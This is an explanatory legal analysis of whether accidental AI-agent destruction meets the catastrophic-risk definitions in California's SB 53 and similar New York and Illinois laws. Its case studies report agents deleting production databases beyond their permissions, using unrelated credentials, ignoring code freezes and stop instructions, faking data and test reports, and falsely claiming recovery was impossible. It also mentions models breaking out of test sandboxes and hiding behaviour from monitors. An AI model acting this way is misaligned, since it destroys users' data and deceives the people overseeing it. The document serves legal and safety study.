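# Whether accidental destructive actions by AI agents count as catastrophic harm under frontier AI laws

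## What the laws count as catastrophic, and where accidents raise a question

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires the companies building the most powerful AI models to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents to the state. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). New York and Illinois have since passed laws with the same definition of catastrophic risk. Among other things, the definition covers what a model does when no person is supervising it. For much of that conduct, the test is whether a human who did the same thing would have committed murder, assault, extortion or theft.

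Accidents fit that comparison badly. Suppose a hosting company sets an AI agent to clear out old test servers. (An agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it run commands, change files or use online services.) The agent mistakes a group of live customer systems for test machines and wipes them, along with their backups, causing more than $1 billion in property loss. Nobody asked it to touch those systems, and nobody was watching when it did. Whether this event meets the law's definition depends on more than the size of the loss. If a human technician had made the same error, whether she had committed a crime, and which one, would depend largely on what she knew and intended. No court or regulator is known to have ruled on how that reasoning applies to an AI agent.

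### The definition, part by part

The text stands in section 22757.11 of California's Business and Professions Code, which Counsel Stack, a legal database, reproduces in its codified form. Its subject is a "foreseeable and material risk". The risk has to come from a frontier developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model, and it has to be a risk that this activity will "materially contribute" to harm above one of two thresholds:

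- death or serious injury to more than 50 people;
- more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it.

Either threshold is enough. Property may be tangible or intangible, which on a natural reading includes the files and databases that an agent can most easily destroy. The full act, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also excludes a fall in the value of shares from property loss, so a collapse in the hosting company's stock after the accident would add nothing to the total.

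A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and a frontier developer is anyone who has trained one or begun to. In the server example, the act's duties therefore fall on the model's developer, not on the hosting company that set the agent to work. The developer is linked to the accident because it deployed the model, which the act defines as making it available to a third party. If the agent had run on a smaller model, the same billion-dollar loss would fall outside the definition.

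The harm must also arise from "a single incident", so a year of unrelated small deletions should not add up to a catastrophe. In that incident, the model must be doing one of three things. The first is giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", which this reference calls the control clause. The third is carrying out a cyberattack, or the equivalent of one of the listed crimes, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

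That last provision contains two separate tests. Under the cyberattack clause, an unsupervised cyberattack counts in itself, with no comparison to a human offender. Under the crime-analogy clause, other unsupervised conduct counts only if it would have been murder, assault, extortion or theft (including theft by false pretense) had a human committed it. The essay *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* sums up the whole provision as "autonomous crime", which blurs this difference. The difference matters for accidents because the cyberattack clause, which doesn't require a comparable human crime, may not require a criminal's state of mind either. Section 22757.11 defines neither "cyberattack" nor "evading", so their meaning is a separate question.

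The list of crimes is short and closed. It leaves out manslaughter and vandalism, probably the first offences a lawyer would think of for carelessly killing someone and for destroying property.

The definition excludes risks from information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, and risks from lawful activity of the federal government. It also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". Agents always work through other software, so a developer might invoke this exclusion after a deletion. It would not help much in the server example, because the agent chose the targets and issued the commands.

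Neither "accident" nor "intent" appears in the definition. The act comes closest to the subject in its opening findings, where the Legislature records a concern about catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions" and gives hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. Malfunctions are unintended, so the Legislature plainly had some unintended behaviour in mind. Someone arguing that accidents count would cite this passage and the provision that the act "shall be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes". Their support is limited, though, because findings explain a statute without adding to its operative terms, and the control clause alone may account for the word "malfunctions", without stretching theft or assault to cover honest errors.

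### Four kinds of critical safety incident

A catastrophic risk is a possibility. A critical safety incident is an event, and section 22757.11 recognizes four kinds:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts), changes them or copies them out, all without authorization, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and harm results.
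3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Suppose an agent confuses two sets of servers and wipes the wrong one, but nobody is hurt. The only category on this list that could apply is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, because tampering with weights and loss of control both require death or injury, and the agent has deceived no one. Whether the wipe is a reportable incident therefore depends on the definition of catastrophic risk, including its crime-analogy clause. An accident that injures even one person is reportable if it counts as "loss of control", even without 50 victims or a parallel crime.

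The list used to be wider. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis for a hearing on September 11, 2025, records that amendments meant to address opponents' concerns narrowed certain categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". The same amendments merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into catastrophic risk. The harm requirement means that near misses mostly go unreported. If an engineer had cut the agent's access before any customer lost anything, the developer would have had nothing to report unless the agent had also deceived it.

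### What depends on the definitions

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should implement the act, explains the reasoning behind the law. AI companies hold much of the relevant expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies gain ways to check their claims. Under this arrangement, the definition of catastrophic risk determines what a company has to disclose.

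The heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Each must publish and follow a frontier AI framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and how it responds to critical safety incidents. Each must also send the California Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every quarter unless it sets another reasonable schedule.

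Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, and large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. Every developer must also report a critical safety incident to the Office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Civil penalties run up to $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can seek them, and only from large developers.

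Because the definition concerns a risk, it matters before any harm occurs. A large developer preparing to release a model has to decide whether accidental mass deletion by an agent belongs in its risk assessment. If such a deletion could never meet the definition, the act does not require the developer to assess that possibility or address it in its framework. The act also protects staff responsible for managing these incidents when they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety "resulting from a catastrophic risk". For that purpose, it restates the definition to cover foundation models generally, without the computing threshold.

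SB 53 uses the comparison with human crimes only to decide which conduct counts. If a model does something that would be theft if a human did it, that does not make the model a thief in law or its developer an accomplice. The act penalizes failing to publish or report, making a misleading statement, or breaching the company's own framework. A developer that had met all of those duties would owe no civil penalty under SB 53, however severe the accident, although other law, such as negligence law, would still apply.

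In practice, the developer will be the first to interpret the definition, because its incident report must include "the reasons the incident qualifies". The Office of Emergency Services reviews what developers send and may review reports from the public. A court would consider the question only if the Attorney General sued or an employee brought a whistleblower claim. The public would see little of this, because incident reports are exempt from California's Public Records Act and the Office's annual summaries, which begin in January 2027, will be anonymized. A developer may already have reported such an accident, or decided not to, without the public knowing. The Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, but the act does not require it to do the same for catastrophic risk.

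In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and into the systems of outside organizations. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI then asked California to amend SB 53. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The proposal, as Engadget quotes it, has no dollar threshold and does not compare the model's conduct to a human crime.

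### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally used different and in some respects broader wording. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment on March 27, 2026 (AI Law Wiki, *New York RAISE Act Amendments*, 2026), and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk, with the same thresholds, three kinds of conduct and exclusions. It also repeats California's four kinds of critical safety incident. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* also treats the two definitions of catastrophic risk as the same.

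New York's surrounding provisions differ from California's in ways that bear on accidents. A developer in New York would have 72 hours to decide whether the wiped servers must be reported, compared with fifteen days in California, and the clock can start once it learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Penalties in New York reach $3 million for repeat violations. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services has what Morrison Foerster describes as broad rulemaking authority, so New York is more likely than California to issue an official interpretation. New York's legislature also adopted California's finding about catastrophic risks but left out the words on malicious uses and malfunctions, which removes one argument that the law covers accidents.

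Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the text of the bill, defines catastrophic risk by the same two thresholds and three kinds of conduct. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls this definition "virtually identical" to those of the other two states.

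Congress could still override all three. As of November 29, 2026, the main attempts to override state AI laws were an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of them a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A pending House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would limit new state requirements for AI developers on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, but one of its two sponsors now wants stricter state laws to survive.

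### How criminal law grades a state of mind

Applying the crime-analogy clause requires knowing what makes conduct a crime. Most crimes combine an act with a mental state, or mens rea, meaning that the offender must have intended, known or disregarded something. The Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many states have borrowed from, ranks these mental states from most to least blameworthy. New York's penal law uses nearly the same scale. California's older code has no comparable scale and uses terms such as malice alongside intent and criminal negligence, but the same distinctions appear throughout the state's law.

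A man whose job is to empty a storage unit might drive a neighbour's boxes to the dump along with everything else. He acts with intent if he wants her to lose them. He acts with knowledge if he only wants to finish early but knows that the boxes are hers and that the dump will crush them. He is reckless if he notices a different name on some of the labels, realizes that the boxes may well belong to somebody else, and loads them anyway.

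In a case of criminal negligence, it never occurs to him that the boxes might be someone else's, although her name is on every one and he had to cut a padlock to get in. His failure to notice must be a gross departure from the care a reasonable person would take, not just ordinary carelessness. Finally, he may be without fault, as when the warehouse gave him her unit number in writing, the door was open, the boxes had no labels, and any careful person would have done the same.

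The neighbour loses her boxes in all five versions, but whether the man has committed a crime, and which one, depends on his state of mind, because each offence sets its own minimum level of fault. An offence that requires intent does not cover a man who was only reckless, however much he destroyed. A few offences, mostly regulatory ones, require no fault (strict liability), but this is rare for serious crimes against people and property.

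Wiping the servers could fall at several points on this scale. If everything the agent could read marked the live systems as test machines, a human in its place would be close to blameless. If the agent wrote in its logged reasoning that the machines might be live, and its next step was the delete command, a human in its place would look reckless. This assumes that a line in a log can be treated as equivalent to a person's awareness of a risk.

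## Mistakes, misread instructions and harmful goal pursuit in real cases

Most public information about destructive AI agents comes from the people whose data they destroyed. Between July 2025 and July 2026, three users gave detailed accounts of a coding agent wiping a live database, and the Financial Times reported that an Amazon agent had caused an outage. None of these losses came close to $1 billion, and none of the accounts mentions an injury. But in each case somebody tried to work out what the agent had "known" when it acted. A court applying the crime-analogy clause would have to do the same after a much larger loss.

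### Two questions that separate the accidents

Did the agent represent the harm it was about to cause, and did it represent that it lacked permission? An agent represents a fact when information about it is present in the agent's processing and can affect what the agent does next. This doesn't require consciousness. The clearest evidence is a line stating the fact in the reasoning that many models write before they act, although a model may also have information that it never writes down.

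The hosting company's agent made a mistake of fact when it wiped live systems that it had identified as test machines. It did not predict that the wipe would hurt anyone, and it treated the wipe as the task the company had given it.

Suppose the manager types "clear out everything in the old cluster", meaning the test machines there. The agent notes in its log that the cluster also holds live systems, but wipes those too, treating their loss as part of the request because the message said "everything". This is a misread instruction, an action based on a mistaken view of what someone asked or allowed the agent to do. It is also an error of fact, about what someone meant, but it deserves its own heading because some crimes, including theft, can depend on whether the offender believed the owner had agreed.

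In a third version, the agent runs out of disk space halfway through the job. It writes in its log that the live systems take up plenty of space and that its instructions don't cover them, then wipes them anyway. This is harmful goal pursuit, in which an agent takes an action because it serves the task, even though its reasoning identifies the action as harmful or unauthorized. If an agent takes a step it has identified as unauthorized but believes is harmless, and damage follows, the unauthorized step is harmful goal pursuit and the damage is a mistake.

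Purposeful wrongdoing differs from all three because the harm itself is the aim, as when a competitor uses an agent to ruin the hosting company. If the agent in the third version had a harmless way to reach its goal, such as a spare disk, it would no longer have a reason for the wipe, but the competitor's agent would still go ahead.

Harmful goal pursuit is an accident only in the sense that neither the developer nor the user wanted the loss. The agent's action can still resemble intentional harm. A man who crushes his neighbour's boxes because he needs the floor space intends to crush them, even if he has nothing against her. Of the three kinds, harmful goal pursuit is the most likely to match a crime.

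### Google DeepMind's division of risks

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's approach to preventing severe harm from advanced AI, and they draw a line in nearly the same place. They describe four areas of risk:

- **Misuse:** a user instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend.
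- **Mistakes:** the system produces a short sequence of outputs that directly cause harm, without knowing that they would. An agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance.
- **Structural risks:** harm arises from the interaction of many people, organizations or AI systems, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it.

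The areas overlap, and Shah and colleagues warn that they do not form a strict categorization.

Most harmful goal pursuit would fall under misalignment. Misread instructions have no category of their own, but they probably belong with mistakes, since the agent does not know that the harm is unwanted. Shah and colleagues measure harm against the developer's intent, whereas in most of the reported deletions the agent went against a user's wishes.

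The larger difference lies in the word "knowingly". Shah and colleagues deliberately define knowledge broadly, to cover both the system and the process that trained it. A system counts as knowing when the reason for its harmful output is a factor that it could in principle have predicted. It is enough that researchers could train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to detect the factor, even if the system can't put it into words. Reasons that lie wholly in the system's surroundings don't count. For example, if a system makes a joke about death to someone who is at a funeral, and nobody has told it about the funeral, the joke is a mistake.

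DeepMind's notion of knowing suits engineers, because a flaw inside a model needs different repairs from a gap in what it was told, but it fits criminal law less well. A person with a bias she has never noticed does not act knowingly in the legal sense, but a model with a comparable bias would count as knowing under DeepMind's notion. Some of what DeepMind classes as misalignment would therefore be negligence in a human, or no fault at all. Conversely, an agent that lacked a crucial fact made a mistake in DeepMind's sense, but a human who failed to check the same fact might be criminally negligent. A developer's internal label for an incident is therefore a poor guide to whether the crime-analogy clause covers it.

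Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of their plan. They expect standard safety engineering, such as testing, to work about as well against AI mistakes as against human ones, and they consider severe harm from mistakes significantly less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment. They still suggest some remedies, including automatically checking an action before it runs and keeping AI away from situations with extreme stakes. All this assumes that someone applies the engineering, but at least one ordinary precaution was missing in each of the three database deletions.

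### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people building software businesses. In July 2025 he was making an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language requests. The Stack reported that the agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the information about the case comes from Lemkin's posts during the project.

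The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) describes a user who complained on July 18 that Replit's agent had been covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports, and had lied about a unit test, an automated check on one piece of code. He then found that the agent had deleted his database. Fortune reports that, by his account, this happened during a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any change to live systems, and that the agent wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

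In a later video, Lemkin described another database that the agent had filled with 4,000 fictional people. He said he had told it eleven times, in capital letters, "not to do this". The Register reports that remark directly after the fictional people, so the warnings may have been about invented data rather than the deletion.

The agent's own messages are separate evidence. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote of "a catastrophic error of judgement" and of months of work destroyed in seconds. It wrote that it had run commands without authorization, panicked when database queries came back empty, and gone against an instruction not to proceed without human approval. It also told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database.

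That last claim was wrong. Lemkin wrote on July 19 that the rollback had worked, although Fortune reports that he recovered the data manually. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback feature that covered database changes.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent, while working in development, had deleted data from the live production database. He wrote that this was unacceptable and should never be possible. He said Replit had backups and a one-click restore. The company had begun to separate development and production databases automatically and was working on a mode in which the agent could only plan and chat. In the statements that Fortune and The Stack quote, Masad does not discuss the invented data or explain why the agent ran the command.

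The Stack notes that Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and without them the case fits more than one definition. If the freeze was clearly in the agent's context, and the agent also represented that its command would destroy data, this was harmful goal pursuit. If the agent took the freeze to cover source code but not the database, it misread an instruction. That misreading is less plausible if the freeze covered code "and action", as Fortune reports, than if it covered only code.

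The empty query results suggest a third possibility. The agent may have thought the database was already empty or broken, so resetting it would do no harm. It would then have broken the freeze knowingly but destroyed the data by mistake. This reading depends on the agent's own messages, which are the weakest evidence in the case.

Lemkin tried another freeze on July 20 and reported that the agent violated it seconds into the day's first exchange. He concluded that such tools offered no way to enforce a freeze. If he was right, the freeze was only an instruction in the conversation. Such an instruction is one of the inputs that affect a model's output, and if the model doesn't follow it, no technical barrier stops the command.

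The invented data and false reports misled the only person supervising the work, though they destroyed nothing. The false claim about the rollback could have done more damage, because a user who believed it might have given up on recoverable data. Lemkin later told Fortune that he would have challenged the agent on that point if he had known what he had since learned.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to handle reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On April 24, 2026, the programming agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's database, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

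PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for trying out changes before they go live. The login details available to it did not match what the system expected. To get past this, it set out to delete a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.

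Deleting a volume required an API token, which works as a password between programs. The agent looked for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway's system also accepted it for other operations, including deletion. The agent sent a single request, which took nine seconds to delete the production database and the backups Railway kept on the same volume.

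When Crane wrote his post more than 30 hours later, the latest backup he could use was three months old, and Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything newer. That Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental offices that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

On April 27, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware. In Railway's public statement, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms that the customer got everything back. He explains that Railway keeps another set of backups offsite in case of disaster, and that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable in the interface. Railway has since changed its system so that a deletion requested in this way can be undone for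 48 hours.

Accounts differ on whether the agent misread an instruction. Crane writes that it acted "entirely on its own initiative". Abdelwahab agrees that nobody had told it to delete a database and describes the deletion as a step it took toward fixing something unrelated. He adds that an agent acts on its interpretation of a task, which can drift. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary on the organization's incident monitor, attributes the event to the agent "misinterpreting a routine task", which would make it a misread instruction. Crane's post does not support this, because nothing in it suggests that the agent thought he wanted the volume deleted.

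The rules that the agent had supposedly broken were also narrower than the headlines implied. Crane says that PocketOS had configured it with explicit safety rules. His post includes only one about destructive actions, quoted in text the agent wrote afterwards, and it forbids destructive *git* commands unless the user asks for them. Git tracks versions of code, and deleting a volume at Railway is not a git command, so the rule as written did not cover what the agent did. A sensible employee would still see that a ban on the smaller harm implies a ban on the larger one, and the agent made the same argument in its text. The other rule it quoted told it, with an expletive, never to guess.

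Crane later wrote, in a post that a Hacker News reader quoted, that the agent "wasn't autonomous" and had been in plan mode, a setting that Cursor markets as read-only until the user approves. If the agent was in plan mode, it had one more indication that it lacked permission, and Cursor's own safeguard failed. Some readers doubted the claim, and another suspected that such modes are little more than extra instructions to the model. Crane may have meant by "wasn't autonomous" only that he was at the keyboard, which would fit his earlier statement that the deletion was the agent's own initiative.

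Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including ones confined to a single project or environment, but concedes that the token creation process steered users toward the broadest kind. On both accounts, the token made the agent able to delete the volume, but nobody at PocketOS had given it permission to do so.

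The case combines two of the three kinds of accident. The agent met an obstacle, used a credential that nobody had given it for that purpose, and took an irreversible step to get past it. This looks like harmful goal pursuit, provided that the agent represented its lack of permission. The loss of the live data looks like a mistake. The agent later claimed to have guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. If so, it represented the loss of a test copy but not of the live database that PocketOS's customers needed to run their businesses.

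The man with the storage unit could be in the same position. Suppose he takes a key from a colleague's drawer, enters a unit he knows he shouldn't be in, and throws out full boxes that he believes are empty. An offence of entering without permission might apply to him, but an offence that requires him to have known about the destruction would not. If it occurred to him that the boxes might be full, he was reckless. Crane's post doesn't show whether the agent considered the equivalent risk, because it includes none of the agent's reasoning from before the deletion.

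People also make this kind of mistake. Eleven days earlier, in a thread titled *Postgress volume lost* on Railway's support forum, another customer wrote that they had deleted the wrong volume, "the one containing our production data". A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. The customer seems to have been a person who made an honest mistake, and few would call it a crime. Nothing in the post suggests that they had first searched for a credential meant for another job.

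### Cases at the edges of the definitions

A deletion in July 2026 comes closer to a pure mistake. A developer reported on Reddit that Claude Opus 5, working as a coding agent, had wiped the database of a personal website. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the event to July 28. The technical details come from a Russian news report, Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (2026).

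The developer had connected the agent directly to the live database and allowed it to run commands and repair the database's structure. The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing database structure. For some comparisons, Prisma needs a "shadow" database, a disposable copy that it empties and rebuilds. The agent ran a comparison command and gave the live database's address as the address of the shadow database. Prisma then emptied the live database, as it would any shadow database.

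The reset affected all 22 tables and removed user accounts, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared entirely because the outdated files Prisma used to rebuild the database did not include them. A few minutes later, the agent wrote that it had to stop and check for damage, and then that it had destroyed the database and was to blame. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

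No instruction barred the agent from using the live database, since the developer had given it access for this purpose. It apparently did not predict the harm either, because it ran a command for comparing structures and supplied the wrong address. A human who did the same would seem careless, perhaps very careless, but hardly malicious. These details all come from one Reddit user's account.

Clear examples of misread instructions are harder to find. Crane mentions a user who asked Cursor to find duplicate articles, and it deleted a dissertation, applications and the operating system. Reading "find" as "find and remove" might explain the first deletions, but hardly the loss of the operating system. In a December 2025 incident he describes, a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the message, then ran more commands. Misreading is a poor explanation there, because the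 agent repeated the prohibition in its reply. A Cursor employee attributed that incident to a critical bug in how the product enforced plan mode. Crane was an angry customer collecting complaints, and he gives each of these stories only a sentence or two.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The break-in is a far more serious candidate for harmful goal pursuit, and it raises the separate question of cyberattack.

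The Amazon case depends on what counts as permission. In December 2025, one system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, was interrupted for 13 hours. The Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* cited four people familiar with the matter, who said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes and that the agent had decided the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment".

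Amazon rejected this account and blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a set of access rights). It said the event affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the interruption. It called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, according to The Decoder, and told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". An AWS spokesperson also said that, by default, Kiro asks for authorization before taking any action, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*.

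The newspaper had also reported a second outage. In a published reply, Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". The Decoder reports a narrower denial, that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service".

Neither Amazon nor the newspaper's sources deny that Kiro deleted and recreated the environment, but they disagree about what to blame for it. If an engineer approved the step, the agent had permission, and the only question left is whether it predicted the interruption that would follow. If the excessive access rights let the agent act without asking, it may have had no sign that anything was off limits, because access rights that never block an agent don't show it what its user would have allowed.

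Amazon argued that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. This argument is close to the comparison in the crime-analogy clause. An engineer with valid access who rebuilt a system at a bad time would have made an operational error of little interest to prosecutors.

### What "I panicked" is worth as evidence

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent replied that it had guessed without verifying, had not read Railway's documentation, and had run a destructive action that nobody had requested. Crane gave his post the subheading "It Confessed in Writing" and presented the reply as the agent "on the record". Several readers on Hacker News disputed this. One wrote that a model asked about an incident will generate plausible text based on the description in the question.

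That objection is valid but limited. A language model produces text piece by piece, each a likely continuation of the text so far. When Crane asked his question, the agent's context probably included the question, its rules, its commands and their results. A stranger with the same material could have written much of the same explanation. The explanation may also draw on whatever led the agent to send the request, but nothing guarantees that it does.

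An agent's context can strongly shape how it describes its own mistake. In the PocketOS case, the agent began by quoting the rule against guessing, then wrote that guessing was exactly what it had done. Lemkin asked Replit's agent to score the severity of its actions out of 100, which presumed that it had done something wrong. The agent may have said it "panicked" because models learn from human writing, and people use that word when they have done something rash. No public evidence shows that it was in any state resembling panic when it ran the command.

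Replit's agent also told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database, but the rollback then worked. Since the agent was wrong about something he could check, its account of its own motives deserves no more trust.

One Hacker News commenter disagreed, arguing that language models resemble people in many ways and that a person with amnesia might have come up with similar reasons. The comparison is a good one, but it doesn't make the confession reliable, because a person with amnesia would only be guessing, though the guess may well be right.

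Some statements in a confession can nevertheless be useful, because other evidence can test them. The PocketOS text contains several kinds of claim:

| Claim in the agent's text | What could test it |
|---|---|
| Nobody had asked for a deletion | The user's messages |
| The agent had not read Railway's documentation | A log of the files and pages it opened |
| It deleted the volume to fix the credential mismatch | The order of its actions, and any reasoning recorded before the request |
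| It guessed that the deletion would affect staging only | Reasoning recorded before the request, or later tests on the model |

The first two claims are about events, so the records would settle them without a confession. The last claim matters most for a comparison with a human offender, because it separates a mistake from a knowing or reckless act, but there is no simple record to check it against.

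An ordinary action log lists commands, times and the files that the agent opened, so it shows what information reached the agent. If the word "production" appeared next to the volume's name in a file that the agent had read, it is harder to say that the agent had no warning. But a warning can be in a file the agent read and still not affect its output.

Reasoning that the model wrote before acting is better evidence. It predates the damage and any leading question from an angry user, and it was part of the model's input when the model produced the command. A line such as "this volume may also serve production", followed directly by the deletion, would be about the strongest evidence of awareness of a risk that an agent's written record can provide. The absence of such a line proves much less. Shah and colleagues allow that factors a model cannot verbalize may influence its output. They also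 caution that training a model on a monitor's findings could lead it to hide bad behaviour instead of dropping it. If a developer had used a model's written reasoning to train it in this way, a log without such a line would be less reassuring.

A developer could also train a probe to detect whether the model internally distinguishes a live system from a test one, although finding that distinction would not prove that it affected the decision. Investigators could rerun the same situation many times with a single fact changed, for instance by labelling the volume clearly as production. If the deletions stopped, ignorance would be the likelier explanation for the original deletion. If they continued at the same rate, the agent was probably not taking the harm into account at all. These results would show how the model tends to behave, but would leave some doubt about what happened in the original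 case.

Outsiders have almost none of this material for the reported cases. Crane published the command and the later explanation, Lemkin published selected messages, and Amazon's post-mortem was internal. If SB 53 covered the model, Anthropic would have to decide whether to report a case like PocketOS, but even Anthropic might not have all of the material. It might have the model's inputs and outputs, but PocketOS would have the project's rules, Cursor would have the plan-mode settings, and Railway would have the record of which systems used the volume.

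## Whether murder, assault, extortion or theft can be committed by accident

A human technician who wiped the wrong servers could testify about what she had believed, and a jury could decide whether to trust her. With a person in the agent's place, the remaining question is the legal one of whether she committed murder, assault, extortion or theft, the four crimes on SB 53's list. SB 53 does not cite the Penal Code when it names them, but because it is a California statute, the natural reading gives them their meanings in California criminal law.

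On that reading, an honest mistake nearly always rules out theft but does not always rule out assault, and in one unusual situation a person can commit murder by hitting someone he never meant to touch.

### When an accident is a defence

Section 26 of the California Penal Code lists six classes of people who cannot commit crimes. One is people who acted under an ignorance or mistake of fact "which disproves any criminal intent". Another is people who acted by misfortune or accident, if they showed no "evil design, intention, or culpable negligence".

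A mistake excuses a person only if it means they lacked the intent that the crime requires. A burglar who breaks into number 14 thinking it is number 12 has made a mistake of fact, but he still intended to burgle a house.

How careless a defendant can be and still rely on the accident defence depends on the crime. The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3404. Accident* (2025), the state's standard jury instruction on the defence, has two versions. For a crime of intent, the defendant is not guilty if she acted accidentally and without the required intent, so she cannot be convicted for carelessness alone. For a crime of negligence, she is not guilty if she acted accidentally and without the degree of negligence the crime requires. Where that degree is criminal negligence, she can be convicted only if her conduct created a high risk of death or great bodily injury.

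A man who walked out of a store with a hoodie said he had forgotten about it. The California Court of Appeal held that forgetting was not a mistake of fact, because he had not believed anything that would have made it lawful to leave with the hoodie. He could still argue that he did not intend to steal the hoodie because he had forgotten he had it.

In *People v. Anderson* (2011), the California Supreme Court explained why the same accident can excuse one crime and not another. In 2003, Paul Anderson stole a car from an apartment complex. As he drove out around a closing gate, he ran over the car's owner, who died a few days later. Anderson said that he had kept his head down, had not seen her until she was 10 to 12 feet away, and had swerved. A jury convicted him of robbery and first-degree murder. He appealed, arguing that the judge should have told the jurors about the defence of accident.

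Anderson lost. Robbery is theft by force or fear, and the mental state it requires is the intent to steal. Even on his own account, he drove the way he did to get away with the car. Robbery does not also require an intent to hit or frighten the victim, so he was guilty even if he hit her by accident.

In reaching this result, the California Supreme Court treated accident as a way of denying a mental state, not as a separate excuse. It quoted a commentator who considered provisions like section 26 unnecessary because the definition of each crime already sets the fault required. It also reviewed earlier cases in which accident was a valid answer to the charge. In one from 1955, a taxi driver who believed his passenger was attacking him rolled out of the moving cab, and the passenger took the wheel. If the passenger did not intend to deprive the owner of the taxi, he had not committed the crime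 of taking it. In a later case, a man said he had unintentionally opened a door into his partner's face, which would defeat a charge of wilfully injuring her.

### Theft

Theft requires an intent to steal, which normally means an intent to deprive the owner of the property permanently. A traveller who picks up the wrong suitcase at an airport intends to take the suitcase but not to deprive anyone of it, so she is not a thief, even if the bag has someone else's name on it in large letters.

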